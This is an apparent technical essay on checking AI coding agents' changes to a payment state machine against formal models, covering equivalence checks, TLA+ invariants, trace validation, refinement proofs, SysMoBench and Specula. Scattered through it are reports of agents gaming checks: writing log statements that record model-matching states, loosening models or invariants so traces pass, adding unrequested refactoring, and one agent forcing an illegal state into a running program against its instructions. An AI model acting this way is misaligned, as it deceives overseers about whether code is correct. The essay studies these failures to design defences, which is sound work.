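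If a client accepts D straight after A, the code that handles D may use data that only C fills in, or the client may skip a step that authenticates the server. This can happen even though an honest server never sends A followed by D and both sides compare their records of the messages at the end of the exchange. Beurdouche and colleagues found that many TLS libraries accepted unexpected sequences of this kind, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. Some were harmless, but others let an attacker on the network impersonate a server. In the shop, the equivalent of the attacker might just be a second program that calls the refund function without going through the order page.

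### Voided and Refunded

Partition refinement put Voided and Refunded in the same group because neither permits any further action. By that test, an agent could replace both with a single state called Closed. But a refunded payment took the customer's money and returned it, while a voided one never moved any. The shop needs to tell the two apart in its accounts and when a customer asks where the money went. The final-sale example is more serious because a captured final sale also permits no further action, so the test groups it with Voided, although the shop keeps $100 from the final sale and nothing from the voided payment.

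The equivalence test covers only the actions in the table, so somebody has to record any other difference in a form that a tool can compare. One way is to label the states. In Jacobs and Wissmann's example, each state has a yes-or-no mark as well as its transitions, and the first round separates states with different marks even if their transitions match. If each payment state has a mark for whether the shop has ever taken money, Voided has "no" and Refunded has "yes", so the procedure separates them and ends with five groups. Adding an action that only one of the two states permits, such as issuing a credit note for a refund, also separates them.

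The data can also record the difference between a voided and a refunded payment. The TLA+ model records the captured and refunded amounts, so a voided payment ends with both at 0 and a refunded one with both at 100. If the shop's database also stores these amounts, merging the two status words into Closed loses nothing, because reports can use the amounts. Without them, the merge erases the only record of what happened, and no checker can detect the loss.

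### Why the type checker accepts the merge

In the Rust version with one variant per state, the merge would look like this:

```rust
Paid { amount: u64, hold: Option<HoldCode>, receipt: Option<Receipt> },
```

`Option` marks a field that may be empty. After the agent replaces the two old variants with this one, the compiler reports an error everywhere the code still mentions Authorized or Captured. The agent changes the name in each place, and the errors stop when the merge is complete. The compiler checks code against the definition of Payment, which the agent has changed, so the errors effectively list the edits needed to finish the merge.

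If the function that sends money back requires a receipt, the agent still has to decide what to do when a Paid payment doesn't have one. Returning an error keeps the old rule as a run-time check, while making the function's receipt optional removes the rule. A required field that becomes optional is therefore a useful warning sign for a reviewer. The typestate version may not give this sign, because the agent can put capture, void and refund on a single Paid type.

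Phoenix (2026), in *The Constraint Escalation Ladder*, ranks types as the strongest protection against an agent's mistakes and credits them with "Zero false negatives". That holds only for mistakes that the current types rule out, and merging two states consistently throughout the code changes which mistakes those are.

### Comparing the old machine with the new one

A more direct check runs the two versions of the machine side by side. It starts both in Created, gives them the same actions, and looks for an action that the new machine permits and the old one refuses. After authorize, the old machine is in Authorized and the new one is in Paid, which also permits refund. After a capture, the old machine is in Captured and the new one is still in Paid, which also permits void and another capture. The search visits five pairs of states and finds all three illegal moves. It ignores the names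 of states, so renaming them cannot hide the merge. (Concordat's subclass check, by contrast, relies on the names.)

Hendriks, van der Meer and Oortwijn (2022), in *A Multi-level Methodology for Behavioral Comparison of Software-Intensive Systems*, built a tool of this kind at ASML, which makes the machines that print computer chips. It first shows whether two versions differ, then guides the engineer to a diagram of the added and removed transitions. In one case, engineers had moved a component to new technology and expected its behavior to stay the same. The tool found differences in 6 of its 11 functions, caused by the new version no longer calling a logging system. When Hendriks and colleagues removed those calls from the models of the old version, no differences remained. In a larger case, the models had 495,505 states in total.

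Hendriks and colleagues point out that if a new version only adds features, engineers would expect it to permit everything the old version did. The Paid merge meets that expectation because merging only adds sequences. For a refactoring, which is supposed to leave behavior unchanged, a team also has to check that the old version permits everything the new one does.

The ASML models came from logs of real runs, so they contain only what somebody tried. If no test attempts an early refund, the refund appears in neither model and the comparison finds no difference. Mascherbauer and Aichernig's program, which implements the L* algorithm, instead chooses sequences and tests whether the system accepts them. They prove that the machine it learns is never larger than the smallest correct one, and that it is correct if somebody can always supply a counterexample to a wrong guess. In practice, random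 tests often have to supply them. If the tests miss one, the learned machine may have too few states because the program has merged states that the code keeps separate.

The payment machine is small enough to test exhaustively. Its four actions give 84 sequences of one to three steps. Starting from a new payment each time, the old code accepts four of these sequences and the merged code accepts seven. A team can keep the old code's four in a protected file and run all 84 in the merge check. The file lists only actions, so the agent cannot update it just by renaming states.

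This comparison would still miss the merge of Voided and Refunded. It also doesn't check values such as amounts, and it fails if the agent also merges actions, for example by replacing void and refund with "cancel". New features add sequences too, so a person has to decide which additions the team intended.

### Invariants over recorded history

An invariant about amounts of money does not depend on state names. In the merged TLA+ model, NoOverRefund, the rule that the shop never pays back more than it has collected, still catches the early refund. But it misses the other two illegal moves. A void after capture satisfies the rule because it leaves 100 captured and 0 refunded, and a second capture just sets the captured amount to 100 again.

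To catch all three, the model has to add each capture to the total instead of setting the total to 100, and it needs two more invariants:

```
OneCapture   == captured <= 100
NothingKept  == state \in {"Voided", "Refunded"} => captured = refunded
```

The sign `=>` means "implies". An agent could satisfy these invariants without restoring the old states by permitting capture and void only while the captured amount is 0, and refund only when it is 100. The model would then permit the same sequences as the original, and merging the two states into Paid would be harmless because the amounts still distinguish them. Unlike a rule that forbids merging, the invariants let the agent simplify the code as long as the amounts stay correct.

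Invariants can only refer to history that the model records. If an agent deletes the captured amount because nothing seems to use it, any invariant that refers to it has to be changed or removed, and an agent that can edit the invariants can also weaken them.

### Separate types for look-alike values

Two states can be merged by accident when two meanings share a value. The Nomad bridge, a service for moving assets between blockchains, failed this way in 2022. Before acting on a message, one of its programs had to confirm that somebody had proven it genuine. The program looked up the message's root, a value that summarizes a batch of proven messages, in a table and checked whether that root was trusted. On that kind of blockchain, a table entry that nobody has written reads as zero. According to gmhacker.eth in *Hack Analysis*, an upgrade marked zero as a trusted root. Every unproven message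 then passed the check, so anyone could write one that paid out the bridge's funds.

Attackers drained about $186 million within hours, according to *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the company behind Nomad. The complaint also says the company's tests mostly covered valid messages. Like tests of the payment table's legal moves, they could not show that the program had started accepting invalid ones too.

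The program's source code on Moonscan, a site for inspecting one of the blockchains involved, uses the same 32-byte type for the roots and for the codes meaning "none", "proven" and "processed", so the compiler could not tell a missing proof from a root. Phoenix recommends branded types for values that look alike. With these, a TypeScript programmer can give customer numbers and order numbers different types even though both are text, and the compiler then rejects code that confuses them. For Nomad, a sum type with separate variants for "never proven" and "proven under this root" would have forced the program to handle a missing proof before it could check whether the root was trusted.

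This protects against accidental confusion in the code. It does not check data that enters at run time, such as the zero in Nomad's upgrade. An agent can also combine two such types into one, just as it can merge two states.

### Checks on stored data

The Paid merge also affects payments already in the database. The agent would probably write a migration, a script that converts stored rows, to change both "authorized" and "captured" to "paid". Unless another column shows which payments the shop has collected, the migration erases that information, and restoring the old code does not bring it back. A merge check can detect this loss by running the migration on a copy of the data and testing whether a reverse script can reproduce the original rows.

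The database can also enforce rules. A constraint that lists the five permitted status words rejects the first attempt to write "paid". A constraint that the refunded amount cannot exceed the captured amount rejects the record of an early refund, though the code may already have sent the money. Constraints cannot detect a second capture that the code sends to the payment service but never records. The agent can also drop constraints in a migration, so migrations need the same protection as the payment types.

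Two meanings can also merge when two versions of a program run at the same time. The US stock market regulator's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (SEC, 2013) describes how this happened at the brokerage Knight Capital. Knight's new trading code reused a flag that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. In 2012 a technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers. On the eighth, the flag still started Power Peg, which no longer tracked whether it had filled a customer's order. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders on the market in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

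Both versions of the code used the flag consistently, so a type checker would have found nothing wrong in either. A rule against reusing retired values would have prevented the confusion. The SEC also criticized Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving its system with those entering it. Such a control checks an invariant over history on the live system, and it could have limited the damage even though nobody had foreseen this error.

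### Approval of changes to state definitions

In the Nomad, Knight and TLS library cases, people merged the meanings. Documented cases of a coding agent doing so seem to be rare, and no study appears to measure how often it happens. The reasons to expect it are indirect. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that agents' two most common refactorings were renaming variables and changing their types, and merging two states involves both. It also found that 36.6 percent of agents' refactorings were in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) reports that agents' fixes for reported issues frequently contain unnecessary or unsafe refactoring, and that agents with more autonomy add much more of it. One experienced practitioner in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) leaves all refactoring to agents.

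A team therefore cannot rely on commit messages to find merged states. The rule that a person approves every change to the file of payment types is safer, because it applies however the change is described. The reviewer sees that two states have become one and can ask whether any action or report treats them differently. Of these checks, only this review can catch the merge of Voided and Refunded when nobody has recorded the difference. It works only if the reviewer knows the business and notices the problem in a change that looks like tidying.

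Approval also fails if the merge happens outside the protected file. An agent could add a helper function, isPaid, that returns true for both authorized and captured payments, and use it in the condition at the top of the refund function. The protected file still defines five states, but the refund code treats two of them as one. Comparing the permitted sequences would catch this, because that check runs the code.

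### When merging is the right change

Many merges are improvements. Suppose the shop has separate states, with identical rules, for payments captured by card and by digital wallet. Whoever changes the refund rule has to change it in two places, and an agent may find only one. Merging the states removes that risk, and the payment method can remain as an ordinary field.

Too many states can also push people to work around the checks. charly-vibes' *Reviewing Code for Invalid States* (2026), a draft research synthesis, gives the example of a document that may move only from draft to review to approval. When an emergency requires skipping the review, the team must either restructure the code or edit the database by hand, which bypasses the type checker. The synthesis recommends strict state types for financial ledgers and more flexible ones for software such as content management systems. It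 offers no measurements, but the advice is plausible because people will make exceptions the business needs whether or not the types allow them.

The equivalence test helps with this trade-off by identifying safe merges. If the comparison finds the same permitted sequences before and after the change, and the merged states have the same labels and recorded amounts, the merge check can let the change through without human review. The card and wallet states would pass. The Paid merge would go to a reviewer, along with the three sequences it adds.

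## Checking that the code matches the model

A model checker's result applies only to the model. If a coding agent changes the shop's refund function to accept more cases but doesn't update the TLA+ file, TLC will still report no violation. Catching the change requires a separate conformance check, which compares what the running code does with what the model allows.

Code can also drift from its model gradually. In October 2025 a race condition in DynamoDB, Amazon's cloud database, caused an outage. Craig Howard, who works on the system, says his team then built a TLA+ model from old design documents and code comments and found that the original design was correct (quoted in Moreira and Pintor, *A new LLM-friendly library for Model-Based Testing*). The code had since diverged from the design in small details, and some of those differences led to the race. Checking a model at design time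 would therefore not have prevented the outage. *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice* (2024) notes that keeping a model consistent with its code takes a lot of effort, and only three of the 16 papers it covers discuss a way to automate this.

Code can depart from a model by doing something the model forbids, like the early refund, or by being unable to do something the model allows, as when a shop's refund button never works. Davis (2025), in *Conformance Checking at MongoDB*, uses the standard term "refines" for code that avoids the first kind of departure, meaning that every run of the code is also a run of the model. There are four main ways to connect code to a model.

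| Method | What a pass establishes | What needs upkeep as the code changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generate the code from the model | The generated part follows the model, if the generator is correct | The handwritten code around the generated part |
| Generate tests from the model | The code can follow every path that the tests contain | The glue code that connects model actions to program calls |
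| Validate traces | The recorded runs are possible in the model | The log statements, and the translation from program state to model state |
| Prove refinement | Every run of the code is possible in the model | The proof |

### Generating the code

A team can avoid the problem by writing only the model and generating the code from it. PGo, a research compiler, turns TLA+ models into Go programs. For the payment, a short script could read the table of 20 pairs and generate the function that looks up the next state. To allow a refund from Authorized, an agent would then have to edit the table, because the next build overwrites any edit to the generated function. The team can protect the table from such edits.

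The guarantee covers only the generated code. The payment table does not describe how to contact the bank, so a person or an agent writes that part, and their code could send the money before looking up whether the refund is legal. The generator may also have bugs. Davis reports that PGo's developer has been building a trace checker to test whether PGo's output conforms to the source model. Howard, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework*, add that the approach works best for new projects, since an existing system would need rewriting.

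A coding agent can also write the code from the model. In the Malachite project, according to Moreira, the agent received the old Quint model, the new one and the difference between them, while people made the architectural decisions that the model leaves out. The model took about two days and the code about a week, for a change that would traditionally have taken a couple of months. But the agent can mistranslate the model, so the code still needs one of the other checks.

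### Generating tests

A test generator takes paths through the model and makes the real program follow them. It needs two pieces of glue code. One carries out each model action in the program, for example by calling the shop's capture function on a test payment. The other translates the program's state into the model's variables, so the test can compare it with the model's state after every step. Moreira and Pintor's library, Quint Connect, does the rest for Rust programs and reports any model action that has no glue code.

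MongoDB used generated tests on a database for mobile phones. Phones could change data while offline, so the phones and the server had to resolve conflicting changes in the same way. The company had just rewritten the server's code in Go, while the phones still ran C++. Max Hirschhorn, an engineer there, spent two weeks translating the 21 rules for merging changes to lists from C++ into TLA+. The model checker crashed when one user swapped two elements and another moved one, because of an infinite loop that was also in the C++ code. After leaving out the swap, Hirschhorn had the checker output every path for three users who each make one change to a three-element list. The resulting 4,913 tests exercised every branch of the C++ code. The handwritten tests had reached 21 percent of the branches, and millions of runs with random inputs had reached 92 percent.

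The number of tests grows with the size of the model. MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) describes tests for WiredTiger, the storage engine in its database. A model with only two keys and two transactions produces 87,143 tests, which take about 40 minutes to generate and run. That is acceptable for a nightly build but slow for an agent waiting for feedback.

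Tests that follow the model's paths check that the code can do what the model allows, but they can miss code that does more. The payment model has two complete paths, authorize–capture–refund and authorize–void, and the code with the widened refund follows both correctly. The 16 tests of forbidden moves catch the error. Such tests are harder to write when the forbidden event is a particular timing of two threads.

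Moreira and Pintor say that several teams gave up on generated tests because the glue code took too much work to maintain, or because the model had become a second copy of the program. They now have agents write the glue code. A person can review it once, and later runs involve no language model, so the merge check gives the same answer every time. On a project called Emerald, the model and tests took less than a week of one person's work and found a bug the team already knew about.

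### Trace validation

In trace validation, engineers add log statements to the program, run it, and check whether the model could have produced the same log. SysMoBench, a benchmark covered below, splits the log into triples made up of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. TLC then checks each triple separately by testing whether the action can lead from the first state to the second in the model.

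Suppose the shop's tests process two $100 payments after the agent has widened the refund. Each state below gives the status, the captured amount and the refunded amount.

| Payment | State before | Action | State after | Possible in the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Created, 0, 0 | authorize | Authorized, 0, 0 | yes |
| A | Authorized, 0, 0 | capture | Captured, 100, 0 | yes |
| A | Captured, 100, 0 | refund | Refunded, 100, 100 | yes |
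| B | Created, 0, 0 | authorize | Authorized, 0, 0 | yes |
| B | Authorized, 0, 0 | refund | Refunded, 0, 100 | no |

The last triple fails because the model's Refund action requires the status Captured. Each action gets a score: authorize passes 2 of 2 triples, capture 1 of 1, and refund 1 of 2, while void has no triples. The engineer or the agent can tell from the failing triple which step to look at.

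Checking triples separately can miss an invalid starting state. If someone sets a payment to "Captured, 0, 0" by hand in the database, a later refund from that state passes, because the model's Refund action checks only the status. Validating the whole log as one run catches this, because each state must follow from the one before it, starting from Created.

The same check also catches merged states, as long as the model is unchanged. Suppose the agent replaces Authorized and Captured with Paid in the code. The log statement must then translate Paid into one of the model's five state names. If it always writes Authorized, every capture fails the check because the status doesn't change, and if it always writes Captured, every authorization fails. The only accurate translation that passes uses the captured amount to decide, which means the code still distinguishes the two states. Merging Voided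 and Refunded into Closed fails in the same way, even though the equivalence test put those two states in one group.

The translation is therefore part of the guardrail, and the log statements belong with the protected files. An agent could write a log statement that records a state that matches the model instead of the state in the database. A critique on emptysqua.re, a MongoDB engineer's blog, describes this as one way an agent could game a conformance check.

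#### Incomplete logs and overlapping steps

Real logs often leave out some of the model's variables because the values are too large or too hard to collect at one moment. In *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) use TLC to fill in the missing values. A log passes if at least one run of the model matches everything in the log. Even a log containing only "authorize, refund" fails, since no run of the payment model begins that way.

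TLC has to search more states when the log records less detail. In one of their examples, two-phase commit with 12 databases, TLC examined 74 states to validate a log of 73 steps with complete entries. With only the action names, it examined 2.5 million states by breadth-first search, or 27,000 by depth-first search, which can stop at the first run that matches. A log with very little detail may also pass when it should fail, because TLC can fill the gaps with values that the program never had.

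Cirstea and colleagues found differences between code and model in every system they tried. In their two-phase commit program, a coordinator could count "ready" messages instead of recording which databases had sent them. If one database repeats its message after a delay, the coordinator counts it twice and may commit the transaction before the others are ready. This is a merged state, since the count is the same whether one database reports twice or two databases report once. Trace validation reliably detected this error.

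Some mismatches are not bugs. If the shop's code updates the status and the captured amount in two separate writes, an entry logged between them is "Captured, 0, 0", which the model never allows. The engineer has to either log only after both writes, split the model's Capture into two steps, or fix the code. Fixing the code may be right, because a crash between the two writes would leave the payment in that state.

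Steps that overlap in time need a different kind of log. *OmniLink* (Hackett, Wrench and colleagues, 2026) records when each operation started and ended, then uses TLC to look for an order that fits both the times and the model. If two threads of one server refund the same payment at the same moment and both report success, neither order fits the model, which permits only one refund. OmniLink found a previously unknown bug in a published search tree whose design already had a formal proof of correctness.

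### Two attempts on existing systems

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework lets organizations that don't trust each other run a shared service. Howard and colleagues connected a TLA+ model of about 1,100 lines to the roughly 2,200 lines of C++ that keep the framework's servers in agreement. Adding 15 log statements and adapting the test program took a day. Getting most of the traces to pass took about two months of engineering work, mostly spent extending TLC and working out whether the code or the model was wrong at each mismatch. A second, simpler model took a week.

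The work found six serious bugs before any of them affected a customer. In one case, the model and the code differed in what a leader does when another server rejects its data. The engineers changed one line of the model to match the code, and a random search then found a sequence of 34 states that ended in a violation. They turned the sequence into a test, which confirmed that the real system could treat data as safely stored when it was not. An existing test had already triggered another of the bugs, but its assertions were too weak to detect it. An earlier fix had passed every test and gone into the code, but months later the model showed that it was wrong.

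Trace validation now runs in the project's build pipeline. The team merges about 16 changes a week, so manual review after each one would have been impractical.

MongoDB's attempt in 2020 failed. Davis and a colleague tried to validate traces of the company's database server against an existing model. They took a month to work out how to record a consistent state from a program with many threads, and then no trace ever matched the model. In the code, an old leader steps down before a new one takes over, while the model treated both as a single step. They stopped after ten weeks, partly because they would have had to redo most of the work for the next model. Davis would now log events that are easy to observe, such as network messages, and fix each mismatch as soon as it appears.

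The Microsoft team's model matched the code about as badly at the start, so the difference came from the team's willingness to keep changing both the model and the code, and from better tools. By then TLC could fill in missing values and combine model steps. For one of the models, depth-first search cut the time to check a trace from about an hour to under a second.

### A proof that the code refines the model

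A refinement proof covers every run instead of the recorded ones. The engineer defines a function f that turns each state of the program into a state of the model. The proof has to show two things:

f(s₀) ∈ I for every starting state s₀ of the program

f(s) = f(s′) or (f(s), f(s′)) ∈ N for every program step s → s′ that can occur

I and N are the model's initial states and next-state relation. A capture in the shop's code takes several steps, such as sending a request, reading the reply and writing the row. Only writing the row changes f, from Authorized to Captured, and that transition is in N. The widened refund changes f from Authorized to Refunded, which is not in N, so the proof fails at that step. The Paid merge fails earlier if the code no longer keeps the captured amount, because f then can't be defined.

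Refinement does not guarantee that the code can do everything the model allows. For example, a shop that refuses every request never leaves the Created state, so it still refines the model. Generated tests would catch this immediately.

Cirstea and colleagues say it is daunting to build a chain of such proofs from a design down to a running program, partly because ordinary languages give programmers little control over which steps are atomic. Projects such as IronFleet and Verdi have done it for research systems. Changes to the covered code can break the proof, which somebody then has to repair. Agents are reducing that work, but the proofs that Cheng and colleagues had agents write for TLAPS-Bench are about the models and don't connect them to any program.

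### SysMoBench: TLA+ models written by AI

Most existing software has no model. *PaxosLease Revisited* (2026) recommends translating finished code back into a specification and checking the specification, and notes that language models now do much of the work that used to deter engineers. The translation is only useful if it describes the actual code. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how accurately such translations describe the code.

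The benchmark gives a language model the source code of one of eleven systems and asks for a TLA+ model of it. The systems range from a 175-line queue to the 5,360 lines of leader-election code in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. The evaluation has four phases, which check whether the TLA+ is valid, whether TLC can run it, whether it conforms to traces from the real system, and whether it satisfies invariants that the benchmark's developers wrote. The conformance score is the share of logged actions in the code that the TLA+ model reproduces without error.

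In May 2026, the team reported a new run with eleven language models in a post on the blog of SIGOPS, a research association for operating systems. Nearly all of them wrote valid TLA+, but the leading ones averaged about 46 percent on conformance and 41 percent on invariants. Scores were high on the simple locks and fell to between 10 and 50 percent on most of the complex distributed systems. The team had first noticed the problem when Claude wrote a TLA+ model of etcd, a widely used data store. The model passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, but it closely resembled the one in the appendix of the paper on Raft, the protocol etcd uses, and had little to do with etcd's own code.

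The ZooKeeper model that Claude Sonnet wrote shows how this goes wrong. During an election, each ZooKeeper server keeps the votes it has received in a table with one row per sender. When a sender changes its vote, the new vote overwrites the old one. The TLA+ model instead added each vote to a set:

```
recvVotes' = recvVotes \cup {newVote}
```

Suppose server 2 first votes for itself and then for server 3. ZooKeeper's table keeps only the second vote, but the model's set keeps both. A later step that counts votes can then find support for server 2 that no longer exists, so the model enters states that ZooKeeper never reaches. Any violation that TLC finds in those states is a false alarm. The error probably came from textbooks, where accumulating all votes as evidence is a common pattern.

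The other error removed states that do occur. Each election round has a number. When a ZooKeeper server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, it first raises its own number to 2 and then processes the message. The TLA+ model combined the two steps into one condition:

```
m.electionEpoch <= logicalClock[s]
```

This lets a server process a message only if the message's round is no later than its own. A server in round 1 can therefore never process a message from round 2, although that happens in every election. TLC does not explore what follows from such a message, so it would miss any bug there. The safety invariants may still all hold, because the model has fewer behaviors that could violate them.

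Both errors pass the syntax check and TLC's ordinary run but show up as failed triples. Similarly, in the shop, an agent asked to model payment code that already contains the widened refund might write the usual rule, that refunds start only from Captured. TLC would find no violation, even though the model doesn't match the code the team runs.

The scores probably understate what current agents can do, because the benchmark tested language models without an agent's tools. But the benchmark also made the task easier than it is in practice. As emptysqua.re points out, the prompts listed which actions to include and which to leave out, and deciding that is most of the thinking.

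### Specula: repairing the model until it fits

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, describe a system in which coding agents do the whole job without human help. It works in loops:

1. An agent reads the code, documentation and bug reports, and writes invariants, giving its evidence for each.
2. It writes a TLA+ model of the code, along with smaller versions for scenarios that look risky.
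3. It adds log statements to the code, runs it, validates the traces, and repairs the model until they pass.
4. TLC checks the invariants.
5. For each violation, the agent tries to make the real code misbehave in the same way. If it can't, it goes back and corrects the model or the invariant.

Repairs in step 3 are risky because an agent can make any trace pass by loosening the model. In Kudu, a database, each follower copies its leader's log. To get a trace accepted, an agent changed the model so that a follower always replaces the end of its log with whatever the leader sends. The trace passed, but in the new model a delayed message could delete data that the servers had already agreed to keep. TLC reported the broken invariant. In the correct repair, a follower replaces entries only where they conflict with the leader's.

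Trace validation rejects a model that is too strict, and model checking rejects one that is too loose. Suppose an agent sees the failed triple for payment B and loosens the model's Refund action to accept it. TLC then finds a state in which the shop has refunded $100 and captured nothing. If the agent tightens the action again, the trace fails again. Neither version passes both checks, so the agent has to conclude that the code is wrong.

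This depends on having an invariant that the loosened model breaks. Suppose the code allows a void after capture, and the agent loosens the model's Void action to match. The rule that refunds never exceed captures still holds, so both checks pass despite the bug. The invariant NothingKept, which requires a voided payment to end with no money kept, would catch it.

#### What Specula found

Cheng and colleagues ran Specula on 48 open-source systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. They reported 89 to the developers, who have so far confirmed 68 and fixed 24. The confirmations are the strongest evidence because they come from people outside the Specula project.

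One of the bugs is an invalid state transition. SONiC, an operating system for network switches, keeps pairs of switches synchronized through a state machine that advances during an initial handshake. The function that sends the data also advances the state machine one step, which is correct during the handshake. But the same function runs when a switch later requests the data again, and the extra step then moves the machine from its normal operating state into an error state, which it cannot leave until the connection resets. In another bug, a proposed change to the GCC compiler's threading library erased a "cancelled" marker while updating a counter stored in the same number, so some threads stopped while others carried on.

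Specula relied heavily on its loops, repairing its TLA+ model in all 48 systems, its invariants in 36 and its log statements in 33. About 91 percent of the errors in models and invariants took one round to fix. Of the violations that reached step 5, 47.5 percent were real bugs and 48.8 percent came from mistakes in the model or the invariants. A team that puts an AI-written model straight into its merge check, without trying to reproduce each violation, should therefore expect about as many false alarms as bugs.

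Cheng and colleagues also compared Specula with simpler set-ups on five of the systems. Conformance and the other quality measures used SysMoBench's method.

| Set-up | Conformance | Bugs found | False reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 70% | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and TLA+ tools | 75% | 3 | 2 |
| Specula with Opus 4.8 | 100% | 62 | 0 |
| Specula with Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 10 | not listed |
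| Specula with Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 0 | not listed |

Giving the agent a syntax checker and TLC barely helped, so the gain comes from the process around them. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gain comes from pairing the two checks, because Specula also writes more invariants and builds separate models for risky scenarios. The weaker language models followed the process less closely. With Sonnet 4.6, 39 false bugs reached step 5. The agent recognized 33 of them as false, but for the other six it forced an illegal state into the running program to make the bug appear, which its instructions forbid. Opus 4.8 did not do this.

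Checking a system took between 1.4 and 9.9 hours and cost between $19 and $168, with a median of $57. Checking MongoDB cost about $48, compared with $4 for Claude Code alone. This is cheap compared with months of an expert's time, but too slow and expensive to repeat after every edit. A team could run the full process occasionally and use the resulting model, traces and tests in the merge check.

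### Missing paths, missing detail and log statements

Trace validation can't check code that no run has exercised. In one SysMoBench run, an action of a lock in the Asterinas operating system had no triples, because no test had used that function. The void action in the payment log above has none for the same reason. A merge check can fail when an action has no triples, but an action may have many triples and none from the state that matters. If nobody tries to refund an authorized payment, the widened refund passes with a perfect score. Running the 16 tests of forbidden moves with logging on fills this gap for the payment. In a system with many threads, some paths will always be missing, and emptysqua.re notes that nobody has a good way to estimate how many.

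A model also leaves out some details on purpose. SysMoBench represents a server's log by its length and the round of its last entry. Two logs can match on both and differ in the middle, so the check cannot fully judge an action that inspects a middle entry. In the shop, a model that records only the status would accept a $1,000 refund of a $100 payment. Hackett and colleagues argue that a precise but wrong model is more useful than a vague one, because the precise model fails and someone then investigates.

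Writing log statements by hand is the main ongoing work in checking code against a model. Adding a system to SysMoBench took about four days, mostly for logging. Specula automates that work, though judging by the corrections in 33 systems, agents often get it wrong at first. In the payment example, a database trigger (a small program that runs on every change to a table) could record each row before and after the change, whichever function made it. TLC can then infer which of the model's actions matches the change, and none matches a change from Authorized to Refunded.

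But the trigger records only what the code writes to the database. If two servers refund the same payment and both write "Refunded, 100, 100", the second write changes nothing, and the log looks like a single correct refund even though the customer received $200. Logging the messages sent to the payment service, as Davis's advice would suggest, records both refunds.

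## What type and compiler feedback does to AI-written code

Type rules can reject an agent's finished change and also steer the model while it writes. A type system can act on a language model at three points.

| When the check runs | What happens at an error | What the check needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At each token | The software picks a different token, and the model gets no explanation | Access to the model's token probabilities, and a special checker for unfinished code |
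| On a partly written file | The model stops and tries again with the compiler's message | A way to close unfinished code so that an ordinary compiler can read it |
| After an edit | The model gets all the messages at once and repairs the code | An ordinary compiler |

### Checking each token

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and drawing one. Constrained decoding checks each drawn token and, if no valid program could begin with the text so far plus that token, sets the token's probability to zero and draws again.

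Earlier systems mostly checked grammar. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) extended the check to types for a subset of TypeScript. When the models wrote code without constraints, 94 percent of the compile errors were type errors and 6 percent were grammar errors.

An ordinary type checker expects a complete program, so the researchers built a state machine that reads unfinished code one character at a time. It records which variables exist, their types and the type the current function must return. From every state the machine can reach, the code can be completed into a well-typed program. If a token leaves the machine with no next state, the software rejects the token.

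An unfinished expression requires an additional search for a way to complete it with the right type. Suppose the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` requires text. The search starts from the type "number" and follows the operations that TypeScript allows on it. Calling the member `toString` gives text, so the expression can still be completed correctly. The machine therefore accepts `.toString()` as the next step but rejects `, 10)`, which would pass the number as it is. CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)` when unconstrained and `.toString()` under the constraint.

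If such a decoder enforced the payment classes, a model that had written `authorized.` could not continue with `refund`, or even with the letter r, because no method of that class begins with it. The model might instead write `void`, which is the correct action for the support ticket. It might also write `capture()` and then refund the result, which is well typed and legal under the payment table but needlessly charges the customer before returning the money.

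The search skips very complicated types to ensure that it finishes, so the decoder can reject some correct programs. The decoder also supports only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without the constraint and used the constraint only to rewrite the others. They tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on short, self-contained functions.

When the models wrote functions from a description, compile errors fell by 74.8 percent on one benchmark and 56.0 percent on the other. A perfect grammar check would have removed 9.0 and 4.8 percent of them. The number of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5 percent when the models wrote functions and 5.0 percent when they translated them from Python, but by 37 percent when they repaired programs that did not compile.

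The results for Qwen2.5 32B show why the gains in working code are so much smaller. In 636 attempts on the first benchmark, 17 of its programs failed to compile, and the constraint reduced this to 2. This 88 percent reduction could raise the share of working programs by at most 2.4 percentage points, and the share rose from 79.6 to 81.8 percent. Repair gains more because every program in that task starts with a compile error.

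The constraint made generation 39 percent slower on one benchmark and 52 percent slower on the other. Companies that offer their models only through an online interface usually don't expose the sampling process, so outside teams usually can't apply this method to those models.

### Checking a half-written file

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking unfinished Rust code, and the method works with closed models. In the paper's main example, a model writes a function that removes the header from a message. The function makes the variable `tag` refer to the header inside the message, deletes the header on the next line, and then uses `tag`. Rust forbids this because `tag` would refer to text that has changed.

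The error becomes unavoidable as soon as the model writes `tag.` on that last line. The tool takes the text up to that point, adds a placeholder that can have any type, closes the open brackets and gives the result to the ordinary Rust compiler. The tool then translates the compiler's message back to the unfinished file, stops the model and restarts it with the message in its prompt. The model corrects the function by making `tag` a copy of the header.

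The tool should never reject a file that could still become valid. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved this for a small formal version of Rust and argue for it case by case in the full language. In exchange, the tool sometimes reports an error late. Constrained decoding makes the opposite tradeoff. It never allows code that can't be completed into a valid program, but it can forbid good code.

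If the model writes `authorized.void()` after `authorized.capture()`, nothing it adds later can make the code valid, so the tool can report the error immediately. But the tool probably has to wait until the end of the file to report an early `authorized.refund()`, because later code could define a refund method for authorized payments. Among the quarter of errors that the tool reported latest, 90.5 percent involved a name, import, method or function that could still have appeared later in the file.

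The experiment tested each of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.3 Codex, on two Rust tasks. The models had to translate C libraries and write small command-line tools with a library that had recently changed. They had up to 15 or 20 attempts, depending on the task, whether or not they got feedback while writing.

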